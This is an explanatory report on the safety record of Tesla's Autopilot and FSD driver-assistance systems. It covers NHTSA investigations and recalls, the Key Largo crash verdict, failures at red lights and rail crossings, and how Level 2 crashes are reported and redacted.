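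In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. Eleven were "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta. Two were "marginal", and one, from Lexus, was "acceptable". To be rated "good", a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give two kinds of alert within ten seconds of inattention, and add a third or begin slowing the car within twenty. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall, so current versions might rate differently.

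A camera alone doesn't solve the problem either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, examined two crashes involving Ford's hands-free system, which monitors the driver by camera. The NTSB concluded that the monitoring did not effectively counter distraction because drivers could satisfy it with brief glances.

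### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

In the first well-known Autopilot death, in May 2016, a Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In 2017 it recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. Tesla did not respond. The NTSB raised both points again after the 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang. It concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

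NHTSA, which can press for recalls, acted more slowly. It closed its inquiry into the Williston crash without seeking a recall. In August 2021 it opened another investigation after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and emergency vehicles stopped on the road. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002), the stage at which it studies a possible defect in depth.

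NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and sorted them as follows (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| What the investigators found | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver overrode the steering, apparently by accident, while cruise control stayed on | 111 |
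| The car was using FSD Beta | 75 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 |
| The evidence was too thin to tell | 131 |
| Other | 37 |

News reports often quoted the total of 956 crashes, but about two fifths of them provide little or no evidence about Autopilot. The 211 frontal crashes matter most, because 13 of them killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to a driver who was looking. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In a separate set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

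Crash files can't show how often Autopilot drivers looked away without crashing, or how often they prevented a crash. They also can't show whether the same people would have looked away without Autopilot. NHTSA conceded that gaps in the data Tesla receives from its cars left the true crash rate uncertain, and it didn't base its finding on a rate. Its best evidence is that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements at the time, so the monitoring wasn't measuring whether they had seen the hazard ahead.

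NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak driver monitoring with a system that would operate in a wide range of places. If a driver on Autopilot nudged the car sideways, the wheel resisted, and then the automatic steering switched off. Rival systems gave way to the driver and resumed afterwards. Tesla's design gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone, contrary to the manual's instruction to keep their hands on it. The switch-off was also dangerous when drivers triggered it by accident. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had cancelled Autopilot's.

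On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Autopilot cars it had sold in the United States. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with the federal safety agency's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the case, but in describing the defect it wrote that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the feature on and off, and added checks when drivers used it off the highway or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose the feature. Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the highways it was designed for. Few physical recalls reach as large a share of cars as this update did. By the end of 2025, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of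 the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the update worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but did not include them in the recall. When NHTSA's staff tested the system with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

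The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than the test. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three main types, or about 18 a month. Twenty in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month. Tesla could reasonably point to this fall, but it may be smaller than it looks because cars received the update gradually, crash reports arrive late, and NHTSA may have counted the second group more strictly. The covered camera is harder to dismiss, because covering it disables the only sensor that can detect where a driver is looking.

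More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query. Tesla has since stopped selling Autopilot's automatic steering in new cars in the United States, so the query increasingly concerns older ones.

### The Key Largo crash

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had Autopilot on but was pressing the accelerator to exceed its 45 mph limit for that kind of road, and the car was going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

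McGee blamed himself at once and told the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph. These details come from Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which set out what the two sides accepted and disputed before trial.

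According to the court, Autopilot stays engaged while a driver presses the accelerator lightly, though the cruise control warns that it will not brake. McGee got that warning on the display 66 seconds before the crash. The car kept steering and gave no further alert until about 1.65 seconds before impact, when the display showed that Autopilot had aborted. By then the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

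McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the roughly three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla had recorded all of this but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

A Tesla that crashes normally sends the company a "snapshot" of video and sensor records. In this case, Tesla said it couldn't find the snapshot, although it indexes these files by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and by trip, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) explained in an earlier order. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer, and the car turned out to have uploaded its snapshot to Tesla within minutes of the crash,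 the Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company hadn't thought it had the file. Whether or not that was an honest mistake, the plaintiffs needed such data to show what the car had detected, and most people suing a carmaker wouldn't have a hacker to recover it.

The victims' side sued Tesla, arguing that the car was defective because it lacked geofencing (a restriction to suitable roads), a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla replied that McGee had caused the crash. The same defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, but Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. They had never agreed to Tesla's terms or ignored its warnings.

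In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the Benavides Leon parents' loss at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's injuries at about $70 million. Tesla's 33% share came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately.

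Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award reduced to three times the compensatory damages. The reduction would help Tesla only if the court counts just Tesla's share of those damages, which would set the limit at about $128 million. Using the jury's full valuation would set it at $387 million, well above what Tesla owes.

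### Whether misuse is the driver's responsibility

The best statement of Tesla's position is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several industry groups joined. Florida courts ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. They must judge the product by the standards of the year it was made. The brief argues that few cars in 2019 had any of the three features the plaintiffs wanted, so no ordinary buyer would have expected them. Braking for objects outside the lane could also make a car stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind. Companies may decide not to add any safety technology if courts punish them for adding one without three more.

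The argument about braking is a good one, since the plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked in this crash. The argument is much weaker for a driver-facing camera and for limits on where the system can be used. General Motors had been selling Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera on the driver's face, and it worked only on highways that the company had mapped. The NTSB had recommended both kinds of safeguard to Tesla by 2019, although Tesla says NHTSA rejected those recommendations. A jury didn't need hindsight to find that Tesla could have added both in 2019.

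The plaintiffs have a harder time proving causation. Their experts agreed that a geofence would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. People also drop phones and reach for them in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, thought McGee had relied on the car to cover for him, but admitted it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for stopping at signs, but also that he believed the car would not hit a parked vehicle, which gives Cummings's view some support.

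The jury's verdict fits this evidence fairly well, at least on compensation. The jury held McGee mostly responsible, but the law allows Tesla to be partly responsible too. A company that can foresee a kind of misuse and cheaply reduce it has some duty to do so, even if the user is more to blame. Tesla could foresee this misuse because its own system had already recorded it 23 times. A lockout that a driver could clear by shifting into park was a weak penalty for that record. Cummings thought the suspensions Tesla introduced in the 2023 recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day.

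The punitive award is more open to challenge. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The Chamber adds that Florida law bars such awards against companies whose products met industry standards. Reasonable people could accept the jury's finding that Tesla was 33% at fault and still think $200 million excessive. But two days before the crash, Musk told investors that monitoring drivers would stop being useful once the system was much better than a human, which he said might be only months away.

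Tesla's reply is convincing in some cases. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The local sheriff's office charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). A reminder to watch the road would have done little to stop a driver who was fully pressing the accelerator, although a system could in principle refuse to speed up toward a house.

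Most of the crashes in NHTSA's review were less clear-cut because the driver looked away for too long and the car did not warn them effectively. In such cases, it has become harder for Tesla to argue that the manual puts the driver in charge since the company loosened its phone rules. If a driver using FSD now hits someone while texting, Tesla can still make that argument, but it will also have to explain why its software allowed the driver to use the phone.

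## Driving errors of FSD (Supervised) under federal investigation

Some crashes begin with a mistake by the software, and even an attentive driver may have little time to correct it. NHTSA has two open investigations into such mistakes by FSD, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into driving in glare, fog and dust. An earlier case ended in a recall in 2023.

NHTSA's staff look for patterns in owners' complaints, news stories and the crash reports that companies must file. If they find one, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the company for records. They can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, as they did with Autopilot in 2022. If they conclude that the cars have a safety defect, they press the company to recall them. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but most companies agree before that. Koopman notes that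 even a car with an acceptable overall safety record can need a recall for one dangerous behavior.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) of FSD's failures at tasks such as finding the traffic signal for its own lane, reading it correctly and waiting for it to change. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes the case, which covers about 2.88 million cars. The investigation began with 58 reports, 44 of them complaints from owners. Fourteen of the 58 reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. Some news stories have wrongly described all 58 reports as crashes.

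| What the car reportedly did | Owner complaints | Company crash reports | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some owners complained of more than one error, so the rows overlap. In all six company crash reports about red lights, the Tesla drove into the intersection and collided with another vehicle. Four of those crashes injured someone.

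In some of the red-light cases, the car stopped completely before driving into the intersection. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) takes this as a sign that the cameras had detected the light and the software then made a bad decision. The software could also have matched the car to another lane's green arrow. Some owners complained that the display showed the wrong signal.

Either way, the driver has little time to react. A car that pulls away gently, at about 6.5 feet per second squared, travels 13 feet in two seconds and nearly 30 feet in three. A driver with a foot near the brake can stop it before it reaches cross traffic, but one who has relaxed, as is natural while stopped at a red light, may not.

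Tesla usually responds that drivers must be ready to intervene (ABC7 News, *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*). NHTSA accepts that the driver is legally responsible, but is asking whether some of FSD's maneuvers are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". Better warnings would help only up to a point, because software that has misread a light would not detect a problem to warn about. It could still show the driver early that the car is about to move.

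Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. A fix for one intersection may be reasonable if its signals are oddly placed, but it is weak evidence that the car will obey the signals at other unusual intersections.

By December 3, 2025, the count had reached 80 reports (62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four news reports). In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA also asked how many miles customers drove each month with FSD on, which it would need to calculate a rate per mile.

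Tesla took months to answer NHTSA's information request. Its search for words people might use to describe a traffic violation returned thousands of unrelated records. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla also complained that it was answering three large requests from the agency at once. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to finish its accounts of the crashes.

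The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026, with about 80 reports and no recall, according to Sina. A crash reported that month could become part of the case. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Tesla's data confirm that a driver-assistance system was on, but it could have been Autopilot rather than FSD. The difference matters because Autopilot's basic lane keeping was never meant to handle stop signs by itself.

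### Rail crossings

NBC News found about 40 recorded incidents involving FSD at railroad crossings since June 2023, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' May Fail To Stop At Railroad Crossings*. Crossings should be among the easier things for a car to recognize, since an active one has flashing red lights, usually a striped arm across the lane, and a train. One of the owners NBC interviewed, Italo Frigoli, had to slam on the brakes of a 2025 Model Y in clear weather with no other traffic around. In June 2025, a car on FSD in Pennsylvania turned onto the tracks, and the people inside got out a few minutes before a freight train hit it.

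NHTSA told NBC that it had raised FSD's failures at rail crossings with Tesla (Bloomberg Government, *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings*, 2025). In a letter, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal called this "deeply insufficient" and asked for a formal investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The agency did not open a separate case, but it included rail crossings in its definition of the alleged defect in PE25012.

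The incidents continued in March 2026, when a Model 3 on FSD drove through a lowered crossing arm near West Covina, California, at 23 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 75 feet to stop from that speed. To stop in time, the West Covina driver would have had to stop relying on the car a little over two seconds before the arm, when it could still have braked by itself.

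A month later, the Texas owner Joshua Brown had a different problem, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026). His car stopped correctly at a crossing with the arm down and a train in sight, then accelerated without warning. Brown needed "a full second" to react, decided it was too late to brake and floored the accelerator. The car broke through the arm and cleared the tracks less than two seconds before the train passed. Some of the red-light crashes also happened when a car set off again after stopping correctly.

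Tesla had listed better handling of "static and dynamic gates" in its notes for version 14 (Electrek, 2025). The day after Brown's near miss, it began releasing version 14.3, with improvements for unusual objects "extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path". Tesla didn't mention railroads, so the timing may be a coincidence. The problem persisted. In August 2026, the auto journalist Lei Xing approached a crossing at 9 mph on version 14.3.7, then the newest build, with the lights flashing and the train's horn sounding. The car slowed but kept going until Xing braked, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026).

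The videos are good evidence that these failures happen, because they show the signals, the car's path and often the FSD display. They don't reliably show how often the failures happen, because drivers rarely post videos of ordinary stops at crossings.

### Glare, fog and dust

When a camera faces a low sun, part of its image turns white, and fog or dust washes out the contrast. FSD therefore needs what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software that detects when the images have become unreliable and warns the driver in time. Tesla built one when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. Radar works through fog and glare, so removing it took away an independent check on what lies ahead.

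NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) covering about 2.41 million cars on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. One was a November 2023 crash in Arizona in which a car on FSD killed a pedestrian. By the end of this stage, the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one other injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency included further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

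An alert at that point is nearly useless, because even the fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed about two seconds to take over. In Tesla's defense, a human driving into the same sun might have crashed too, and nine crashes is a small number for so many cars. But Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labeling kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

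Tesla's main response was a software update, which it began developing on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway. On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the problem with glare. This seems to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings can preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas, but they can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum or show what is behind dust.

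On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering about 3.2 million cars. It was concerned about both the original detection system and the updated one, and it still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. It is examining six more crashes. The Autopilot case took 18 months to go from this stage to a recall. At the same pace, any recall here would come in about September 2027.

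Critics of Tesla's camera-only design say that software can't solve the physical problem of blinded cameras. Tesla's supporters answer that people also drive by sight and that the system keeps improving with more data. The critics are right about the physics, but a car that can't see well can still be safe if it slows down or hands control to the driver early enough. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras are blinded, and hasn't said that a car needs radar or lidar.

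Recognizing poor camera visibility more often would mean more interruptions for the driver, which Tesla has been trying to reduce. Its 2026 release notes, as copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, describe the software keeping control through "temporary system degradations" and recovering without the driver. Keeping control makes sense when a camera loses the picture for half a second under a bridge, but it would be dangerous if the software mistook a long stretch of glare for a short one.

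### The 2023 recall and its remedy

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA had found that the software could go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without fully stopping, enter an intersection on a yellow light without enough caution, and respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. A year earlier, it had recalled nearly 54,000 cars because FSD Beta would roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla had designed the software to do this, although it is illegal.

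The remedy in both cases was an over-the-air update, which the car downloads through its own internet connection, so owners don't have to visit a service center. Musk called the word "recall" anachronistic for this, but legally it is still a recall, so the company has to notify the regulator and the owners, fix the defect for free and report how many cars it has fixed.

The 2023 update changed how FSD Beta handled yellow lights, making it consider how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would need to enter and leave the intersection, and how far across it would get before the light turned red, according to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*. An engineer or a regulator can inspect a rule like that, but a year later Tesla replaced much of the code with the end-to-end model, which has no separate rule for yellow lights. Tesla now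 improves its handling of traffic lights by training on difficult examples from customers' cars, so checking a fix means testing the car at many intersections.

In 2025 NHTSA was again collecting reports of Teslas going straight from turn-only lanes, one of the errors covered by the 2023 recall. The fix may never have worked well enough, or it may have been lost when Tesla replaced the software, but the public record doesn't show which. Even if a recall of FSD corrects a behavior, later software may not preserve the correction. This is less of a concern when a recall replaces a physical part, such as a brake hose.

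Over-the-air updates also let a company fix a possible defect without calling it a defect. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every software change related to the traffic violations and to say whether it would file a recall for each and, if not, why. The investigation covers all versions of FSD, so the release of version 15 does not end it.

Tesla's driverless cars are attracting similar complaints. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Robotaxis speeding in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

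### Miles between interventions

These cases can't be used to work out how often FSD makes a serious mistake. Tesla claimed 6.4 billion miles on FSD by November 2025. Dividing that by the 80 reports gives one traffic violation every 80 million miles, which is implausibly low because most drivers who brake in time never report the error to the government.

The best-known independent test is by AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates cars for the auto industry. In 2024 its testers drove more than 1,000 miles on version 12.5 in Southern California and intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. That count includes interventions of all kinds, and the software is now more than two years old. Owners who log their drives on a website reported a little under 500 miles between critical interventions for version 13 in early 2025, but they are enthusiasts who choose their own routes and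 decide for themselves what was critical. Electrek's estimate of about 2,000 miles for version 14 is rougher still. The trend is clearly upward, but these numbers measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

As the software improves, its error rate also becomes harder to measure, because estimating a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 events. If critical interventions come every 2,000 miles, that means 200,000 miles on one version of the software, or about 15 years of driving for a typical American. If they come every 50,000 miles, it means five million miles. Tesla usually releases another version long before any outside group could collect that much data.

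Individual owners' experience is weaker evidence of how often FSD fails than it seems. Brown said the Texas crossing was the first time FSD had let him down in more than 40,000 miles. Even if that is accurate, one failure in 40,000 miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 7,000 miles and one in 1.6 million. The public also knows about Brown only because his car failed. Tesla can measure the failure rate much better because its cars can record when a driver takes over, but it has not published a figure in miles.

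## How Level 2 crashes are reported

Under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021, 106 named companies must report serious crashes that happen with a Level 2 system or an ADS in use. Carmakers don't have to tell the government how often drivers take over from their software. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month as spreadsheets, and news stories that count Autopilot and FSD crashes usually rely on them.

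### From the crash to the public file

Around 12:45 a.m. on July 12, 2026, a rideshare Model 3 turned left off Route 301 in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, and failed to yield to a Harley-Davidson going straight. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, matched the police account to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

Tesla's duty to report began when it had notice of the crash. In NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), notice means information from any source and in any form, including data from the car, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. Even an unproven allegation counts. Teslas normally send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla can know about a crash within minutes. But a bad enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, as Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained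 in a letter that Markey's office (2026) published. Tesla's deadline would then run from when it heard about the crash some other way.

A crash is reportable only if the Level 2 system was engaged, or the driver tried and failed to engage it, at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A driver going 45 mph could switch the system off, drive almost 2,000 feet by hand and still have a reportable crash. NHTSA chose a wide window because drivers need time to take back control and are sometimes unsure whether the system is on.

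A Level 2 crash must then meet at least one of four conditions:

- Somebody died.
- Somebody went to a hospital for treatment.
- An airbag deployed in any of the vehicles.
- A vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", which means anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.

The Maryland crash met the first and the last, since motorcyclists count as vulnerable road users.

Tesla had five calendar days after receiving notice of the crash to file a report, with no extension for weekends. If it received notice on the day of the crash, the report was due on July 17. A company that doesn't have all the facts by the deadline reports what it has. If it later receives important new information about certain items, such as the severity of the injuries or whether the system was engaged, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA doesn't require it to look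 for that information, so if a victim dies weeks later and nobody tells the company, the data could still list that person as injured.

NHTSA then publishes the report in a monthly release. The release of May 15, 2023 covered reports received by April 15, according to NHTSA's *SGO-2021-01 Data Element Definitions*. On that schedule, a report filed on July 17 would just miss the August release and appear in mid-September, when Lambert wrote about the crash. The public version gives the month of the crash but not the day, and omits the last six digits of the car's identification number. For the Maryland crash, it lists a left turn at 20 mph and a system status of "Verified Engaged".

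### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, and replaced the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| | Before June 16, 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle was towed but no other condition applies | Reportable | Not reportable |
| The same crash with an ADS | Reportable | Reportable |
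| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Reportable if one was involved | Reportable if a vehicle struck one |
| Deadline for the first report of a serious crash | One or five days, depending on the crash | Five days |
| Months with nothing to report | Company files a report anyway | No filing |
| Crash involving two companies' products | Both report it | One reports it, unless the other has different information |
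| Minor property damage with an ADS | No minimum | Damage over $1,000, or the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Most of these changes only reduce paperwork, but the first one means NHTSA gets less information about crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* calls it the most notable change. If a car on Autopilot drifts into a barrier and breaks a wheel, but no airbag goes off and nobody needs to go to a hospital, Tesla no longer has to report the crash. Owners can still complain to NHTSA, but many won't.

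NHTSA says it concentrated on the types of report that had most helped its investigations, and that it rarely learns much from "fender benders" with minor damage. This is reasonable for scratched bumpers, but a crash that leaves a car unable to drive away is more serious, and NHTSA still requires such crashes to be reported if the car has an ADS. The agency justifies the difference by saying that an ADS does all the driving without a human.

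### What Tesla keeps out of the public files

NHTSA lets companies claim three parts of a report as confidential business information: the name or version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, a written account of what happened. If a company ticks a box on the online form, the public version automatically hides the first two. To hide words in the narrative, the company must put brackets around them, and NHTSA asks for such claims to be "narrowly tailored". The company must also send a letter supporting the claim. If the claim is properly filed, NHTSA keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel rules on it.

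Tesla makes all three confidentiality claims on virtually every report. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA staff can read the full reports, so the redactions mostly affect researchers, journalists and drivers who want to know how the system fails.

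Outsiders often can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on during a crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash on Route 55 in New Jersey. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the public file doesn't show which of the two it was. NHTSA is investigating the two products separately.

Lambert's matching method can sometimes narrow down which system was in use. The public files still give the city, road type, speed and time of the crash, which he compares with police statements and local news. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) covers a Model Y that turned left in Batavia and killed a teacher. The headline names FSD, but the summary of Tesla's data mentions only driver assistance. FSD is a natural guess because Autopilot doesn't make turns at intersections, but the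 30-second window means the driver could also have used Autopilot on the main road, switched it off and made the turn by hand. The same uncertainty applies to the Maryland crash, and Tesla's narrative might resolve it.

The redactions may also hurt Tesla. When a driver overrides Autopilot by flooring the accelerator, as in the fatal Texas house crash, the public file can look much like the file for a crash the software caused.

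Tesla defended its redactions in court in 2025, after The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the full records. It argued that competitors could use the records to compare how well different versions of its hardware and software perform. That commercial interest is real and gives some support to hiding the software version. It seems a weaker reason to hide the crash narratives, since a competitor would probably gain little from reading that a Tesla turned in front of a motorcycle, and Ford publishes its own narratives.

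Senator Markey's office asked NHTSA in June 2026 why it allows Tesla to redact all of these details, since the agency seems to have the power to reject confidentiality claims. NHTSA had partly answered this in May in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about extending the order. It wrote that it must follow federal law on confidential information and would keep reviewing whether it can release more.

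### The counts for 2026

Tesla reported 135 Level 2 crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and 236 for July, according to Lambert. July's figure was a record, even though Tesla no longer has to report crashes in which a tow-away is the only trigger, which its earlier monthly totals included. Late reports could still raise the July figure if it counts crashes by the month they happened, as the chart in Lambert's earlier article does.

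Four of the July crashes were fatal and killed seven people. Tesla marked all four "Verified Engaged", meaning that data from the car confirmed the system's use. The order's definition of "engaged" doesn't require the software to have been driving at the moment of impact. Lambert reports that nobody had told the public that Autopilot or FSD was involved in any of the four.

Tesla's monthly count rose by about 75% between March and July. Growth in use probably explains some of that, since FSD subscriptions rose 67% in the year to the third quarter, but subscriptions are unlikely to have grown enough in four months to explain all of it. People also drive more in summer, and in 2026 Tesla was sending newer software to owners of older cars, who may have used it more as a result. The software or its supervision could also have become worse. The public files can't show how much each of these contributed.

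NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year across the industry. It originally called this a high-end estimate, but in May it said the number of reports arriving under the new rules was consistent with it.

### Why the counts don't rank carmakers

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Lambert. That doesn't show that its system is the most dangerous. The number of reports a company files depends on three things:

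reports = crashes per mile × miles driven with the system on × share of those crashes the company hears about

The public knows only the number of crash reports, which doesn't measure safety. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under its crash-reporting order or ask how many cars a company has on the road.

Companies also differ greatly in how much they learn about crashes. Many Level 2 cars record little about whether the system was on, and some can't send the data to their makers. Consumer Reports (2026) cites the two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, that the NTSB examined. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators contacted it a month afterward. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, not to report crashes.

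Tesla files 85% of the reports, almost six times as many as all the other companies combined. If Tesla learned of all its crashes and the others learned of only half of theirs, Tesla would have only about three times as many crashes. If its customers also drove about three times as many Level 2 miles, the crash rates would be equal. These assumptions are only an illustration, but nothing in the public files rules them out. Lambert thinks Tesla has the most Level 2 miles of any carmaker.

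The comparison could also be worse for Tesla. By model year 2025, about half of new vehicles in the United States were available with hands-on Level 2 steering, so competitors' cars may together have driven far more Level 2 miles than people assume.

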